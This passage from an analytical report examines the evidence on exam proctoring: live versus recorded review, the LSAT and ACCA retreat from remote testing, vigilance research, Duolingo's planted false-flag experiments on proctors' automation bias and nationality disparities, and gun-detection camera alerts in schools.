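Other randomised or controlled comparisons have found smaller effects from proctoring. In *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams*, students without a proctor scored only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. The proctored group did finish significantly faster. Unproctored students may have used the extra time to look up answers, or to work more calmly. The experiment in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* found no significant overall effect of webcam recording on intelligence test scores. Its participants received a fixed payment whatever their score, so they had little reason to cheat, and answers to reasoning problems are hard to look up. The same article found lower scores under proctoring in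 9 of 14 recent studies, most of them on academic exams.

The largest differences tend to come from weaker designs. *Cheating in online courses* compares students before and after two courses introduced webcam recording. Topaz and Bahl (2026), summarising it in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, report that average scores were 18.6 percentage points lower with recording in economics and 13.5 lower in geography. They caution that stress or other differences between the terms could explain some of this. Speth and Burr (2025), in *Impact of proctored examinations on students' performance*, found a smaller gap in a pharmacology course, where scores averaged 79.5% without proctoring and 75.3% with it. Only two of the six exams individually showed a significant difference, and a different instructor ran each term. Within the proctored term, scores did not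 differ significantly between students who used Proctorio at home and those with a proctor in the room. This is consistent with both forms of proctoring deterring cheating equally, but Proctorio was offered to students who lived further away, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Proctorio makes a similar argument in a case study. Scores on unproctored quizzes bunched near the top and spread out again once proctoring began. The company acknowledges that this was not a randomised trial. If proctoring deterred cheating, one would expect roughly this pattern whether the software caught many cheaters or none.

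Group averages also can't show which students cheated. Topaz and Bahl examined a course at Brown University in which 59 students averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.06, so a student's midterm score barely predicted their final score. Answers produced by AI could explain this, but so could a final that tested different skills, and Topaz and Bahl conclude that no one can tell from the scores which students, if any, had used AI. To discipline a student, a university needs evidence about that student, which flagging software is supposed to help reviewers find.

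### Tests with planted cheaters since Twente

There appears to be no peer-reviewed experiment from 2025 or 2026 that plants cheaters among honest students and measures how many of each a webcam system flags. The method is feasible, however. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* describes mock exams in 2019 and 2020 in which researchers told some students to cheat, though they were testing statistical indicators rather than webcam monitoring.

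The closest recent test comes from a company, Caveon. Its *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) reports that undercover candidates broke the rules in more than 100 real certification and licensing exams, some remote and some in test centres. They completed over 90% of their assigned cheating and theft tasks undetected. In the remote exams, 91% used printed notes unnoticed, and 31% left the camera's view and returned without being challenged. These were mostly low-tech violations in exams with real proctors, so the results address two of the objections to the Twente study, though the undercover candidates still had nothing to lose if caught.

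Caveon sells exam security software as an alternative to constant observation. The data may be older than the press release suggests, since Caveon had already presented the main finding at a conference in 2024. The release also gives no false positive rate, so a proctor who challenged every candidate would score perfectly on its measure.

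## The LSAT and live human proctoring

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is an entrance exam for American law schools. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs it, moved it online in May 2020 because of the pandemic. According to National Jurist's *LSAC to end remote LSAT starting August 2026 over security concerns*, candidates could choose from 2023 between a test centre and their own home, where a proctor watched them live. In August 2026, LSAC began requiring nearly all candidates to take the test at a centre again.

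### What a live proctor sees and does

LawHub's *Getting Ready for Your Remote LSAT*, a guide on LSAC's test website, describes what a proctor from the testing company Prometric does before the exam. The proctor confirms the candidate's identity, asks for a full camera sweep of the room, including the space above and below the desk, and launches the test only after a security check. A live proctor can ask the candidate to repeat a blurred room scan, which the Twente staff could not do because they were reviewing recordings.

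Prometric's *ProProctor Product Sheet 2020* (2020) says the company's proctors can answer questions during the exam and stop a test if a candidate behaves suspiciously. Examity (2023) describes proctors who can also pause a test, which protects the questions if a candidate loses the connection. This power to intervene is the main thing a later reviewer lacks. A reviewer who discovers the next day that someone copied the questions can recommend cancelling the score, but it is too late to prevent the copying.

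The later reviewer can also rewind, watch one candidate at a time, and compare the recording with the candidate's answers. To prevent leaks, Prometric's proctors never see the exam content, so they can't notice when someone is answering hard questions implausibly fast.

Prometric's *ProProctor* gives a general standard, not specific to the LSAT, of eight candidates per proctor. ProctorExam's *How to change the student proctor ratio* gives a range of 1 to 13 candidates per proctor, and Agora's *Proctor exams online* recommends that one examiner watch 25 to 50 people. The LSAT has four 35-minute sections, so a candidate would get an average of 17.5 minutes of a proctor's attention at Prometric's ratio and less than three minutes at 50 candidates per proctor. "Live proctoring" therefore guarantees little unless the company also states the ratio.

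Prometric's software locks the browser, blocks forbidden keystrokes, tracks head movements and flags suspicious behaviour for the proctor. Prometric (2024) describes three layers of staff, from check-in to the end of the exam, with software that alerts them to possible problems. A proctor who follows these alerts is as susceptible to automation bias as any other reviewer.

### LSAC's return to test centres

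LSAC first withdrew online testing only from mainland China. It announced on 18 August 2025 that it would suspend the online test there after the October sitting, according to Yona's *Online LSAT Testing To Shut Down in China Over Cheating Concerns*. Susan Krinsky, LSAC's head of operations, blamed organised, commercial cheating. She wrote in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China* that the businesses involved claimed to sell help with virtually every standardised test. LSAC had no test centres in mainland China, so nobody could take the LSAT there after October. About 500 people had taken it there in the 2024–2025 cycle, according to ABA Journal's *Based on allegations of cheating services, online LSAT testing will be suspended*.

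The wider decision followed in February 2026. Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, described test centres as a further deterrent to cheating, though "not a panacea". She also gave a practical reason for the change. Technical or other problems stopped a few candidates from finishing, and most of them were testing remotely. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, 26,559 people took the LSAT in August 2025, 39% of them remotely. LSAC planned more than 32,000 places in test centres for August 2026.

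Krinsky also wrote that only about 40% of candidates were remote, but they accounted for most score holds, which delay a result while LSAC investigates. If they had just over half of the holds, remote candidates were about 1.5 times as likely as test-centre candidates to have a score held. If they had 80%, they were six times as likely.

Neither ratio is an error rate, because a hold, like a flag, does not establish that someone cheated. Krinsky did not say how many of the held scores LSAC later released and how many it cancelled. If it released nearly all of them, remote testing made many honest people wait. If it cancelled nearly all of them, there was probably more cheating at home, or at least more that LSAC could detect.

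Candidates who tested at home may also have differed from those who tested at a centre. Anyone planning to cheat had a reason to choose the home test, but so did people with certain disabilities and people who lived far from a centre. A dropped connection at home might lead to a hold even when no one cheated. Holds, like the flags in California, can't show how much cheating the proctors missed.

LSAC presumably knows how its investigations ended and may have had better evidence than it published. Mike Spivey, an admissions consultant, told the ABA Journal that it would be interesting to see how many people now reach the top score bands. A drop would be consistent with less cheating, but it could also occur because some honest candidates do worse in an unfamiliar room.

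LSAC kept live proctoring for candidates it exempts from in-person testing. LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* exempts candidates whose disability accommodations require remote testing, US military personnel stationed abroad and their families, candidates in North America more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space, and candidates whose centre closes unexpectedly. In *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, Krinsky promised "heightened security measures and real-time human proctoring" for all of them.

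One of those measures is a second camera. LSAC's *Second Camera for Remote Testing in 2026-2027* tells candidates to place a smartphone to one side, about two arm's lengths away, with the desk and its surroundings in view but not the screen. This covers part of the area that laptop cameras missed at Twente. A proctor with eight candidates would also have 16 camera views to watch instead of eight, unless LSAC assigns fewer candidates to each proctor for these exams.

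### ACCA and the exams that stayed online

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an international accountancy body, also ended most of its remote exams. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* explains that all exams held in fixed sessions moved to centres from March 2026, except in countries without centres. ACCA stopped selling remote places for its on-demand exams in November 2025, with the same exception. It kept one qualification, a diploma in sustainability, available remotely everywhere.

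ACCA's stated reason is that changing technology threatens the security of remote exams. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, and that ACCA described AI as having brought matters to a "tipping point". ACCA did not compare cheating rates at home and in centres when it explained the decision. The decision, like LSAC's, is evidence of what an experienced exam body believes about remote supervision, but it doesn't measure how well proctors perform.

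Most ACCA candidates already used centres, but the change meant a long journey for some of the others. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes students who said Northern Ireland had a single centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. One student described a 280-mile round trip.

The GMAT, a business school admission test, still has a live-proctored online version, and the GRE, which many graduate schools accept, can still be taken at home with a second camera. GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?*, an article on an admissions website, describes this as a bet that better security can keep ahead of cheating at home. The article also argues for remote testing on grounds of access, noting that travel and lodging for a bar exam can cost $340 to $500 a sitting. LSAC accepts part of that argument by exempting distant candidates. How good the bet is depends on how much cheating the extra security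 stops, which can't be determined from travel costs or the continued sale of home tests.

### How well people watch for rare events

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces psychological research on watching for occasional signals to Norman Mackworth. In 1948, he reported that people detected fewer signals the longer they watched, with a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, people watched a clock-like dial for double steps of its pointer, and 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

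*Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review of ways to counter the effect, cites a 15% fall in detection within 30 minutes. More than three-quarters of the LSAT's testing time comes after the first half hour. Proctors who answer questions or check in new candidates get some of the interruptions that helped in the laboratory, but they also stop watching everyone else each time.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say its cause is still unsettled. In some experiments people became worse at telling signals from everything else, while in others they only became more reluctant to report a doubtful signal. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking. The cause matters to an exam company because a proctor who has stopped looking needs a break, whereas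 one who hesitates to report may need a clearer rule about when to step in.

Rarity also makes people more likely to miss a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the lower rate, they also decided much faster that no tool was there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

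*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that other researchers have since found the effect with driving hazards, moving stimuli, baggage scans and mammograms. Training doesn't remove it, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners also showed it. The difference was even larger in a game in which players look for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

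*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Proctors seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

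Researchers disagree about how many of these misses are avoidable. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people often missed rare targets because they responded too quickly, and caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

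Both explanations favour reviewing recordings over watching live. A reviewer can replay a doubtful moment, but a live proctor who looks away misses it unless someone checks the recording. Reviewers also encounter misconduct more often. In the worked example, it occurred in 14% of flagged sessions, compared with 1% of all sessions, so reviewers should be less inclined to assume that nothing is wrong. At the same 1% base rate, a proctor watching eight LSAT candidates at a time would have a cheat to catch about once every 29 hours of work. These experiments did not use exam proctors, however, and a candidate who picks up a phone may be much easier to notice than a tool in a cluttered picture.

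The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. In the probe-trial experiments, researchers planted known targets and told people whether they had found them. This helped mainly with the kind of target they had planted. An exam company that staged phone use to keep its proctors alert might therefore make them better at spotting phones but not notes.

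### Costs and remaining threats

Prometric does not advertise a price per candidate, but the labour cost is easy to estimate. The 17.5 minutes of watching plus an assumed ten minutes of one-to-one check-in make 27.5 minutes of a proctor's time per candidate. At an assumed $25 an hour, that costs about $11, compared with an LSAT registration fee of $253. Even if the true cost were twice as high, wages alone would probably not be a reason to give up remote testing.

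Having enough proctors available at the right moment is harder. The remote candidates of August 2025 would have filled about 1,300 groups of eight. Tipping the Scales' *Proctoring Issues Plague Thousands of LSAT Test Takers* reports that the first time Prometric ran the LSAT, one candidate with a 10:30 start was still waiting at 1:15, and the system had at one point opened a video call with nobody else on it. A shortage of live proctors stops people from starting the exam, while a shortage of reviewers afterward delays results.

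Live proctoring can stop a violation before it affects the score and resolve innocent problems that would otherwise be flagged. It does little about candidates who saw the questions in advance, because they don't need to do anything suspicious during the exam. Both a live proctor and a later reviewer would probably notice nothing unusual. Test centres have the same problem if an exam body reuses leaked questions. LSAC also monitors scores for irregularities and has said it will take legal action against businesses that sell cheating services.

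## The Duolingo English Test: checking the reviewers with planted false flags

People take the Duolingo English Test at home, at any hour, without a live proctor, and proctors review the recording afterwards. The test lasts about an hour, and more than 5,900 academic programmes accept its scores, according to the company's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025). Duolingo calls reviewing recordings an upgrade on live proctoring. The company is defending its own product, but the laboratory work on rare targets gives the claim some support. Duolingo has also tested its proctors with flags it knew to be false, and in the first round the proctors accepted half of them.

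### From the recording to the certificate

During the test, a desktop application blocks copying and pasting, screen sharing and unauthorised software. After the recording is uploaded, software analyses more than 75 behavioural and environmental factors, according to Duolingo. It estimates whether a chatbot wrote the test taker's written answers and compares them with web pages and earlier test takers' answers. It also tracks where the test taker looks and checks the audio for notification sounds from hidden devices.

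Human proctors then review every session, flagged or not. Naismith and colleagues say that at least two proctors review each session independently, that a senior proctor or operations manager also reviews it when necessary, and that the process takes no more than 48 hours. But according to TOEFL Resources, a website about English tests, Duolingo staff said in an online question session that one proctor reviewed about 90% of tests and two reviewed about 10%. The website's report is undated, so Naismith and colleagues' manual, from July 2025, is probably the better guide to recent practice.

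Duolingo's proctors open every session, including those the software has not flagged. In the worked example of 10,000 exams, no reviewer saw the 20 cheats whom the software missed. At Duolingo a proctor would open their sessions, but would catch them only by watching the parts of the recording that the software had not marked. It is unclear how much of the unmarked recording proctors watch. Duolingo's job advertisement *Proctor* calls for end-to-end review of each session. But the e-Assessment Association's *AI in Test Delivery*, which describes an award to Duolingo, says that highlighted moments let reviewers concentrate on the relevant segments instead of watching hours of video.

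If Duolingo's proctors watch every recording in full, its review takes much more labour per candidate than live proctoring, although it doesn't need to have proctors ready when a test begins. A live proctor with eight candidates can give each of them 7.5 minutes of attention during a one-hour test. Two proctors who each watched the whole recording at double speed would spend an hour on it between them.

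The advertisement asks applicants for either a certificate and at least two years' experience in teaching English as a second language, or a degree in a subject such as linguistics. According to Duolingo, new proctors train for several weeks with an experienced mentor before they review tests alone. The company divides its hundreds of proctors into three tiers. The first specialises in identity checks and suspicious behaviour, the second spends most of its time on the interview part of the test, and the third handles the most complex cases. Proctors stay anonymous to test takers and to one another.

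The consequences of an accepted flag depend on how Duolingo classifies it. Duolingo's *What are the consequences for violating the rules* lists three categories. "Rule violations" mean that the test environment may not have been secure, and the test taker can try again if any attempts remain. "Possible misconduct" requires strong evidence of outside help, and the test taker loses the test fee. "Evident misconduct" leads to a permanent ban. Test takers can appeal a finding of possible or evident misconduct but not a rule violation. That seems reasonable for a single violation, since a retake is quicker than an appeal. But a pattern of violations on several tests within a year can lead to a one-year suspension, so test takers may be suspended for violations they could not appeal.

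The test taker has 72 hours to file an appeal and should get an answer within four business days. But an honest person accused of copying has little to offer beyond the recording that the proctors have already seen.

### The typing model and the evidence for a flag

The application blocks pasting, so someone who gets an answer from a chatbot on a phone has to retype it, which Duolingo calls copy-typing. The keystroke model can detect this because people who are transcribing have less reason to pause or revise.

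The company can choose a false positive rate of about 1% in advance by collecting typing samples from people who were composing their answers and setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. This method doesn't measure sensitivity. If the best copyists type much like ordinary writers, the threshold will miss most of them. The method also requires the samples to resemble the typing of later test takers. An honest person who drafts each sentence mentally and then types it in one go might look like a copyist, and a group in which this habit is common would get more than its share of false flags.

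Duolingo has built a tool that helps proctors check a test taker's eye movements for corroborating evidence. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes a plot of where the test taker seems to have been looking. The proctor selects a region, such as the area beyond the left edge of the screen, and the software highlights every moment in the recording when the gaze fell there, which the proctor can then click on. This makes searching for notes much faster, but the supposedly independent evidence now depends partly on a second piece of software, which can also be wrong.

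Gaze is also difficult to judge, because people look away from a screen to think as well as to read. Duolingo reports that pairs of proctors agreed less often about excessive looking away than about plagiarism, where the software can display two matching texts side by side. So a proctor trying to corroborate a typing flag often has to rely on gaze, the kind of evidence that reviewers interpret least consistently.

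### Two rounds of planted flags

Belzak and colleagues ran their first experiment in 2025 with 170 sessions whose test takers had already received certified scores, which would stand whatever the proctors decided. They added false copy-typing flags to the recordings and passed them to proctors, who did not know about the experiment. The researchers then revised the guidelines and repeated the experiment with another 170 sessions. They also compared how proctors treated genuine flags, those the model had raised in normal operation, before and after the revision.

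| Share of flags that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flags, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Planted flags, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Planted flags, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Planted flags, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine flags | 9% | 13% |

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With 170 sessions in each round, the 95% confidence interval for the 21-point increase runs from about 11 to 31 points. That calculation treats the decisions as independent, so the interval should be somewhat wider if a few proctors handled many of the sessions.

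The original guidelines listed irregular typing patterns as a supporting sign, and the revised version removed them. The model had raised the flag because of the typing, or seemed to have, so a proctor who cited the typing as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. A proctor who has just been told that someone's typing is suspicious may also find irregularities in almost anyone's.

ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a software company's summary of a talk on the experiments, describes the rest of the revision. In the new text, Duolingo stressed that a flag was only a preliminary alert and that the proctor made the final decision. It also told proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding a flag. Duolingo did not change the model or the proctors' screen. A 21-point improvement is large for a few paragraphs of new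 instructions.

Even so, proctors with the revised guidelines accepted 29% of the false flags, so weeks of training and an explicit rule probably don't eliminate automation bias.

Some of the accepted flags may have had another cause. Proctors disagree with one another even without a flag, and the researchers chose sessions that earlier proctors had passed, so a new proctor would probably have failed a few of them without any prompting. Sending back a third set of certified sessions for review, with no planted flag, would show how many. The figure is very unlikely to be anywhere near 50%, but it could account for part of the 29%. A few of the test takers may also have cheated without being caught the first time.

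### Why ordinary quality checks missed the problem

According to ZenML, the same proctors consistently scored above 90% on Duolingo's calibration exercises. The manual helps explain how both results can be true. In calibration, all proctors judge the same sessions, and the majority's decision counts as the correct answer. If most proctors defer to a mistaken flag, they are scored as correct, and a proctor who rejects it is an outlier who may be sent for retraining.

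The same ambiguity affects Duolingo's report, presented as a success, that about 90% of proctors agreed with the plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. Agreement would be high if the detector were nearly always right or if proctors seldom questioned it. The first explanation is more plausible for plagiarism than for typing, because proctors can check plagiarism directly against the copied text, but the agreement rate alone can't show which is correct. Planted flags can help distinguish the two because their right answers don't depend on any proctor's opinion.

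Consistency still matters because a test taker's result should not depend on which proctor opens the file. Through its monthly reports, Duolingo does find proctors who flag far more or far fewer people than their colleagues. These checks detect individual proctors' errors but miss errors that all proctors share, such as automation bias.

### From planted flags to real test takers

Of 100,000 honest test takers, the model would flag about 1,000, a false positive rate of 1%. If proctors treat these flags as they treated the planted ones, they would accept 500 under the original guidelines and 290 under the revised ones, lowering the rate to 0.5% and 0.29% respectively. When ZenML says that a model with a 1% false positive rate "still led to 50% false accusations", it confuses the share of false flags that proctors accepted with the share of honest people accused, which is a hundred times smaller.

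A second proctor might lower the rate further, from 0.29% to about 0.08% if both had to accept a flag and their mistakes were unrelated. Naismith and colleagues don't say whether both proctors must agree, and proctors who see the same flag and follow the same guidelines will tend to make the same mistakes.

There are also good reasons to doubt the starting assumption. The researchers planted flags in sessions with ordinary typing, from people whom earlier proctors had cleared, whereas the model's own false flags fall on honest people who type as if they were copying. Some of these people may look away a lot, or stare at one spot while they work out a sentence, so a proctor who searches their recordings for corroboration is more likely to find something. Volunteers who compared faces made a similar mistake more often when the software had scored two strangers as highly alike. If the same happens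 with typing, proctors reject a smaller share of real false flags than of planted ones, and 0.29% is too low.

Proctors rejected 9% of genuine flags under the original guidelines, which allows a rough check. If they rejected half of the false ones, at most 18% of genuine flags were false, because rejecting half of that 18% would account for all the rejections. But with a false positive rate of 1%, the share of false flags can be that low only if at least 4.4% of all test takers copy-type. That is possible in a test that can decide a university place. If only 1% of test takers copied and the model caught 80% of them, about 55% of its flags would be false. Proctors could then have rejected no more than about 16% of the false flags, and review would have lowered the false positive rate only from 1% to about 0.84%.

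So copying may be fairly common among people who take this test, proctors may be much worse at recognising the model's own mistakes than planted ones, or the model's false positive rate may be lower in practice than the 1% Duolingo expected. Duolingo could narrow this down by asking senior staff to re-examine a sample of genuine flags without seeing the first decision, though even they would sometimes have to guess.

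The rise in rejected genuine flags, from 9% to 13%, is just as hard to interpret. Belzak and colleagues present it as a trade-off in which stricter guidelines protect honest people but let a few more cheats through. If every genuine flag was correct, the stricter guidelines let through 4 more of every 100 flagged cheats. At the other extreme, suppose that 18% of genuine flags were false and that proctors never rejected a correct one. They would then reject 9% of genuine flags when they caught half of the false ones and 13% when they caught 71%, which matches the observed rates. The whole increase could therefore consist of honest people whom the old guidelines would have failed. The truth is probably between these extremes, since some copyists will leave no trace on the video, but the data don't show that the revision let any extra cheats through.

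### Is it a mistake to trust the flag?

A proctor might defend accepting a flag without further evidence. Suppose that 82% of flags are correct and that 60% of test takers who copy do something visibly suspicious. If the proctor watches the recording and sees nothing suspicious, the chance that the test taker copied falls from 82% to about 65%. Accepting the flag is still more likely to be right than wrong, so a proctor who wanted only to maximise the number of correct decisions would accept it.

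That argument has some force, and it suggests that the proctors who accepted planted flags weren't necessarily careless. They had learned to trust the model's flags, much as people searching for rare targets learn to expect nothing. But at odds of two to one, a third of the flags would be wrong. Duolingo can ban people permanently, and few exam boards would want to do that on those odds. The rule about independent evidence sets a higher standard of proof, and proctors can apply it consistently without estimating probabilities.

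Under this rule, a test taker who copies from a phone below the camera's view and controls their eye movements well will probably get away with it, as most of the Twente cheaters did. The visibility of the cheating therefore limits the system's sensitivity, however good the keystroke model becomes.

### Differences by nationality

Under the original guidelines, proctors accepted 82% of the planted flags on Chinese test takers, 60% of those on Indian test takers and 32% of those on Western test takers. Because the researchers planted the flags themselves, the gap must have come from human review and not from the keystroke model. This bias is separate from the problem critics of proctoring software often worry about, which is that biased software will mislead reviewers.

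Prejudice is one possible explanation. Proctors may also have known, or believed, that organised cheating was more common in some countries, and so needed less evidence to be convinced. Test takers with weaker English might look away more often while they search for words, which would give a suspicious proctor more apparent evidence of cheating. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The revised guidelines narrowed the difference between how often proctors accepted planted flags on Western and Chinese test takers from 50 percentage points to 16. The difference between Western and Indian test takers hardly changed, going from 28 points to 29, but it grew in relative terms. Proctors had been about 1.9 times as likely to accept a planted flag on an Indian test taker as one on a Western test taker, and under the new guidelines they were 3.2 times as likely. If the model falsely flags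 1% of each group and proctors treat those flags like the planted ones, about 0.13% of honest Western test takers would fail review under the new guidelines, compared with 0.29% of Chinese and 0.42% of Indian ones.

These figures rest on small samples: the three groups together had at most 170 sessions in each round, or about 57 each on average. Belzak and colleagues report a p-value of .104 for the Western rise, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten if the guidelines had no effect, yet they treat the rise as significant in their discussion. The Indian rise of 18 points would be borderline even with 57 sessions in each round. Only the Chinese rise, at 53 points, is so large that chance could hardly explain it even with 20 sessions in each round. It is fairly safe to conclude that the original guidelines put Chinese test takers at a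 serious disadvantage and that the revision reduced it. It is much less certain that Indian test takers are now the worst off.

The proctor's own nationality matters too. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) studied Duolingo's ordinary decisions and found that proctors were less likely to report rule violations by test takers of a similar nationality to their own than by others. They found no such effect for gender or age. If sessions are assigned to proctors without regard to nationality, real differences in cheating between countries can't easily explain this pattern, because proctors of every nationality would see the same mix of honest and dishonest test takers.

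They also found tentative signs that decisions based on software flags were less prone to this bias than decisions based on human judgement alone. This can be reconciled with the very unequal treatment that the planted flags produced. Flags that are mostly correct give proctors of all nationalities the same information and leave less room for personal impressions. But when a flag is false, the proctor has only impressions to set against it, so a group that proctors already suspect will suffer.

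### How far the experiment can be trusted

The two rounds used different sessions and took place months apart, and no group of proctors kept the old guidelines, so other changes in between could have contributed to the result. Duolingo reports in earlier research that, before the revision, variation in proctors' decisions about looking away had fallen by more than half on one measure, which it credits to retraining, better tools and monthly monitoring. Similar improvements may account for some of the 21 points. A stronger design would randomly assign proctors to the old or new guidelines and give both groups the same planted flags.

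It is also unclear how long the effect will last. Proctors pay attention to new instructions at first, but may go back to trusting the flags after seeing hundreds that appear correct. A third round a year later, with no further change in the guidelines, would test this.

All three researchers work for Duolingo, which owns the test and gains from showing that it monitors its proctors and corrects problems. Readers can't tell what the company has chosen not to publish. But the first-round results and the results by nationality are embarrassing for Duolingo. A company interested only in good publicity would not have reported that its proctors accepted four-fifths of the baseless flags on Chinese test takers. ProctorU withdrew its unreviewed flags with far less data, and no other proctoring company discussed so far has published a comparable test of its own reviewers.

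### Planted threats at airports

Airport security has used planted cases for much longer. In threat image projection, software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software shows a message that the threat was artificial. It also shows a message if the screener misses the threat. Managers can use the results to find screeners who need more training. Real threats are extremely rare, so the artificial ones also make screeners see threats more often, which should counter the low-prevalence effect.

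Airports plant threats to find out how often screeners miss them (omission errors, in Skitka's terms), while Duolingo planted false alarms to find out how often proctors believed them (commission errors). Doing well on one test doesn't mean doing well on the other. For example, a proctor who rejected every flag would score 100% on Duolingo's planted cases but catch no cheaters.

A proctoring company could test its proctors more fully by planting both kinds. It could mix recordings of actors copying from hidden notes into the ordinary sessions, some with flags and some without. The unflagged recordings would be more informative, because they would show whether proctors notice anything the software has not marked. Caveon ran a similar test with undercover candidates, and live proctors missed most of them.

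The other difference is that airport screeners learn at once whether they were right, so planted images train them as well as test them. Duolingo's proctors did not know that some flags were planted. Keeping this secret gives a better measurement of their ordinary behaviour but loses the chance to train them. If the benefit of feedback is as narrow as it was in the probe-trial experiments, proctors who practised on false typing flags might become more sceptical of typing flags but still trust gaze flags too readily. Frequent planted flags could also make proctors too sceptical, because the software is wrong in every planted case. Mixing in cases of known cheating would guard against that.

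Rating an individual proctor takes many planted flags. If a proctor rejects 14 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for that proctor's true rejection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, which is too wide to distinguish an average proctor from an excellent one. With hundreds of proctors, 170 flags are too few to rate any individual proctor, but they are enough to evaluate a set of guidelines, which is how Duolingo used them.

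### Teaching reviewers to investigate

ZenML reports several lessons that Duolingo drew in 2026. The main one is that proctors should investigate the evidence themselves instead of just confirming what the software suggests. Another is that high-stakes decisions should involve some deliberate friction, such as an extra step before a proctor can accept a flag. Both fit Romeo and Conti's finding that more effort spent on verification reduces complacency. But these are design principles, and the talk seems to have offered a measured result only for the change in the guidelines.

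The talk also cited research from Wharton, an American business school, in which people accepted an AI's wrong answers about 80% of the time. Correct answers raised people's performance by 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 15. If those effects held at every level of accuracy, people would do better with the AI than without it whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Such an average gain is not very reassuring in exam review, where a proctor's mistake harms the test taker.

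Duolingo's screen used to ask proctors only whether the software had correctly detected headphones. If a test taker wore a hearing aid, the software could be right that something was in their ear, even though they had done nothing wrong. Proctors answered no to protect such people, and the system recorded that the software had made a mistake. Duolingo now asks separately whether the object is there and whether it breaks the rules.

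The answers also affect later cases, because companies use reviewers' decisions to train the next version of the software. When proctors wrongly answered no about hearing aids, they trained the model to miss real objects. When proctors accept a false flag, it enters the training data as a confirmed case of copying. A model trained on those decisions may become more confident when it flags the same kind of honest typist, and proctors will then have even more reason to believe it.

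## Gun-detection cameras in schools: who can confirm or cancel an alert

People who review images of possible guns in schools have seconds or minutes to decide, and their mistakes can bring armed police. Duolingo's proctors, by comparison, have up to 48 hours to judge a recording, and test takers can appeal some of their decisions. Two American companies, Omnilert and ZeroEyes, sell software that searches footage from a school's existing security cameras for guns. Both employ people to check the software's flags, but they differ in who decides whether to call the police. In Maryland, armed officers responded to a false Omnilert alert even though three officials had cancelled it.

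### How the software finds a gun

Gun-detection software labels each object in a video frame as, for example, a dog, a person or a possible gun, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Omnilert's software also estimates how likely a threat is. Only flags that reach a set threshold go to a reviewer, Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?*. ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

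The software can flag only a gun that a camera can see, so it can't detect a pistol in a backpack until someone takes it out, which may be seconds before the first shot. A metal detector at the door can find a hidden gun. Microphone systems such as ShotSpotter work without a view of the gun, but they can't give warning before someone fires it.

ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers' screens stay "absolutely blank" until the software flags a gun. This spares reviewers the long, uneventful watching that live proctors do, but they can't notice a gun that the software misses.

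### Who looks first and who calls the police

Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at a flag first. If they think it could be a gun, they send out an alert with images or video of the suspected weapon. In Baltimore County, Maryland, trained staff in the school district's safety department then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) adds that other administrators and staff receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

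ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* (2026) describes an operations centre where military and police veterans work around the clock. If they decide that a threat is valid, they alert the police and the school's security team at the same time. School staff therefore cannot cancel the alert before the police receive it.

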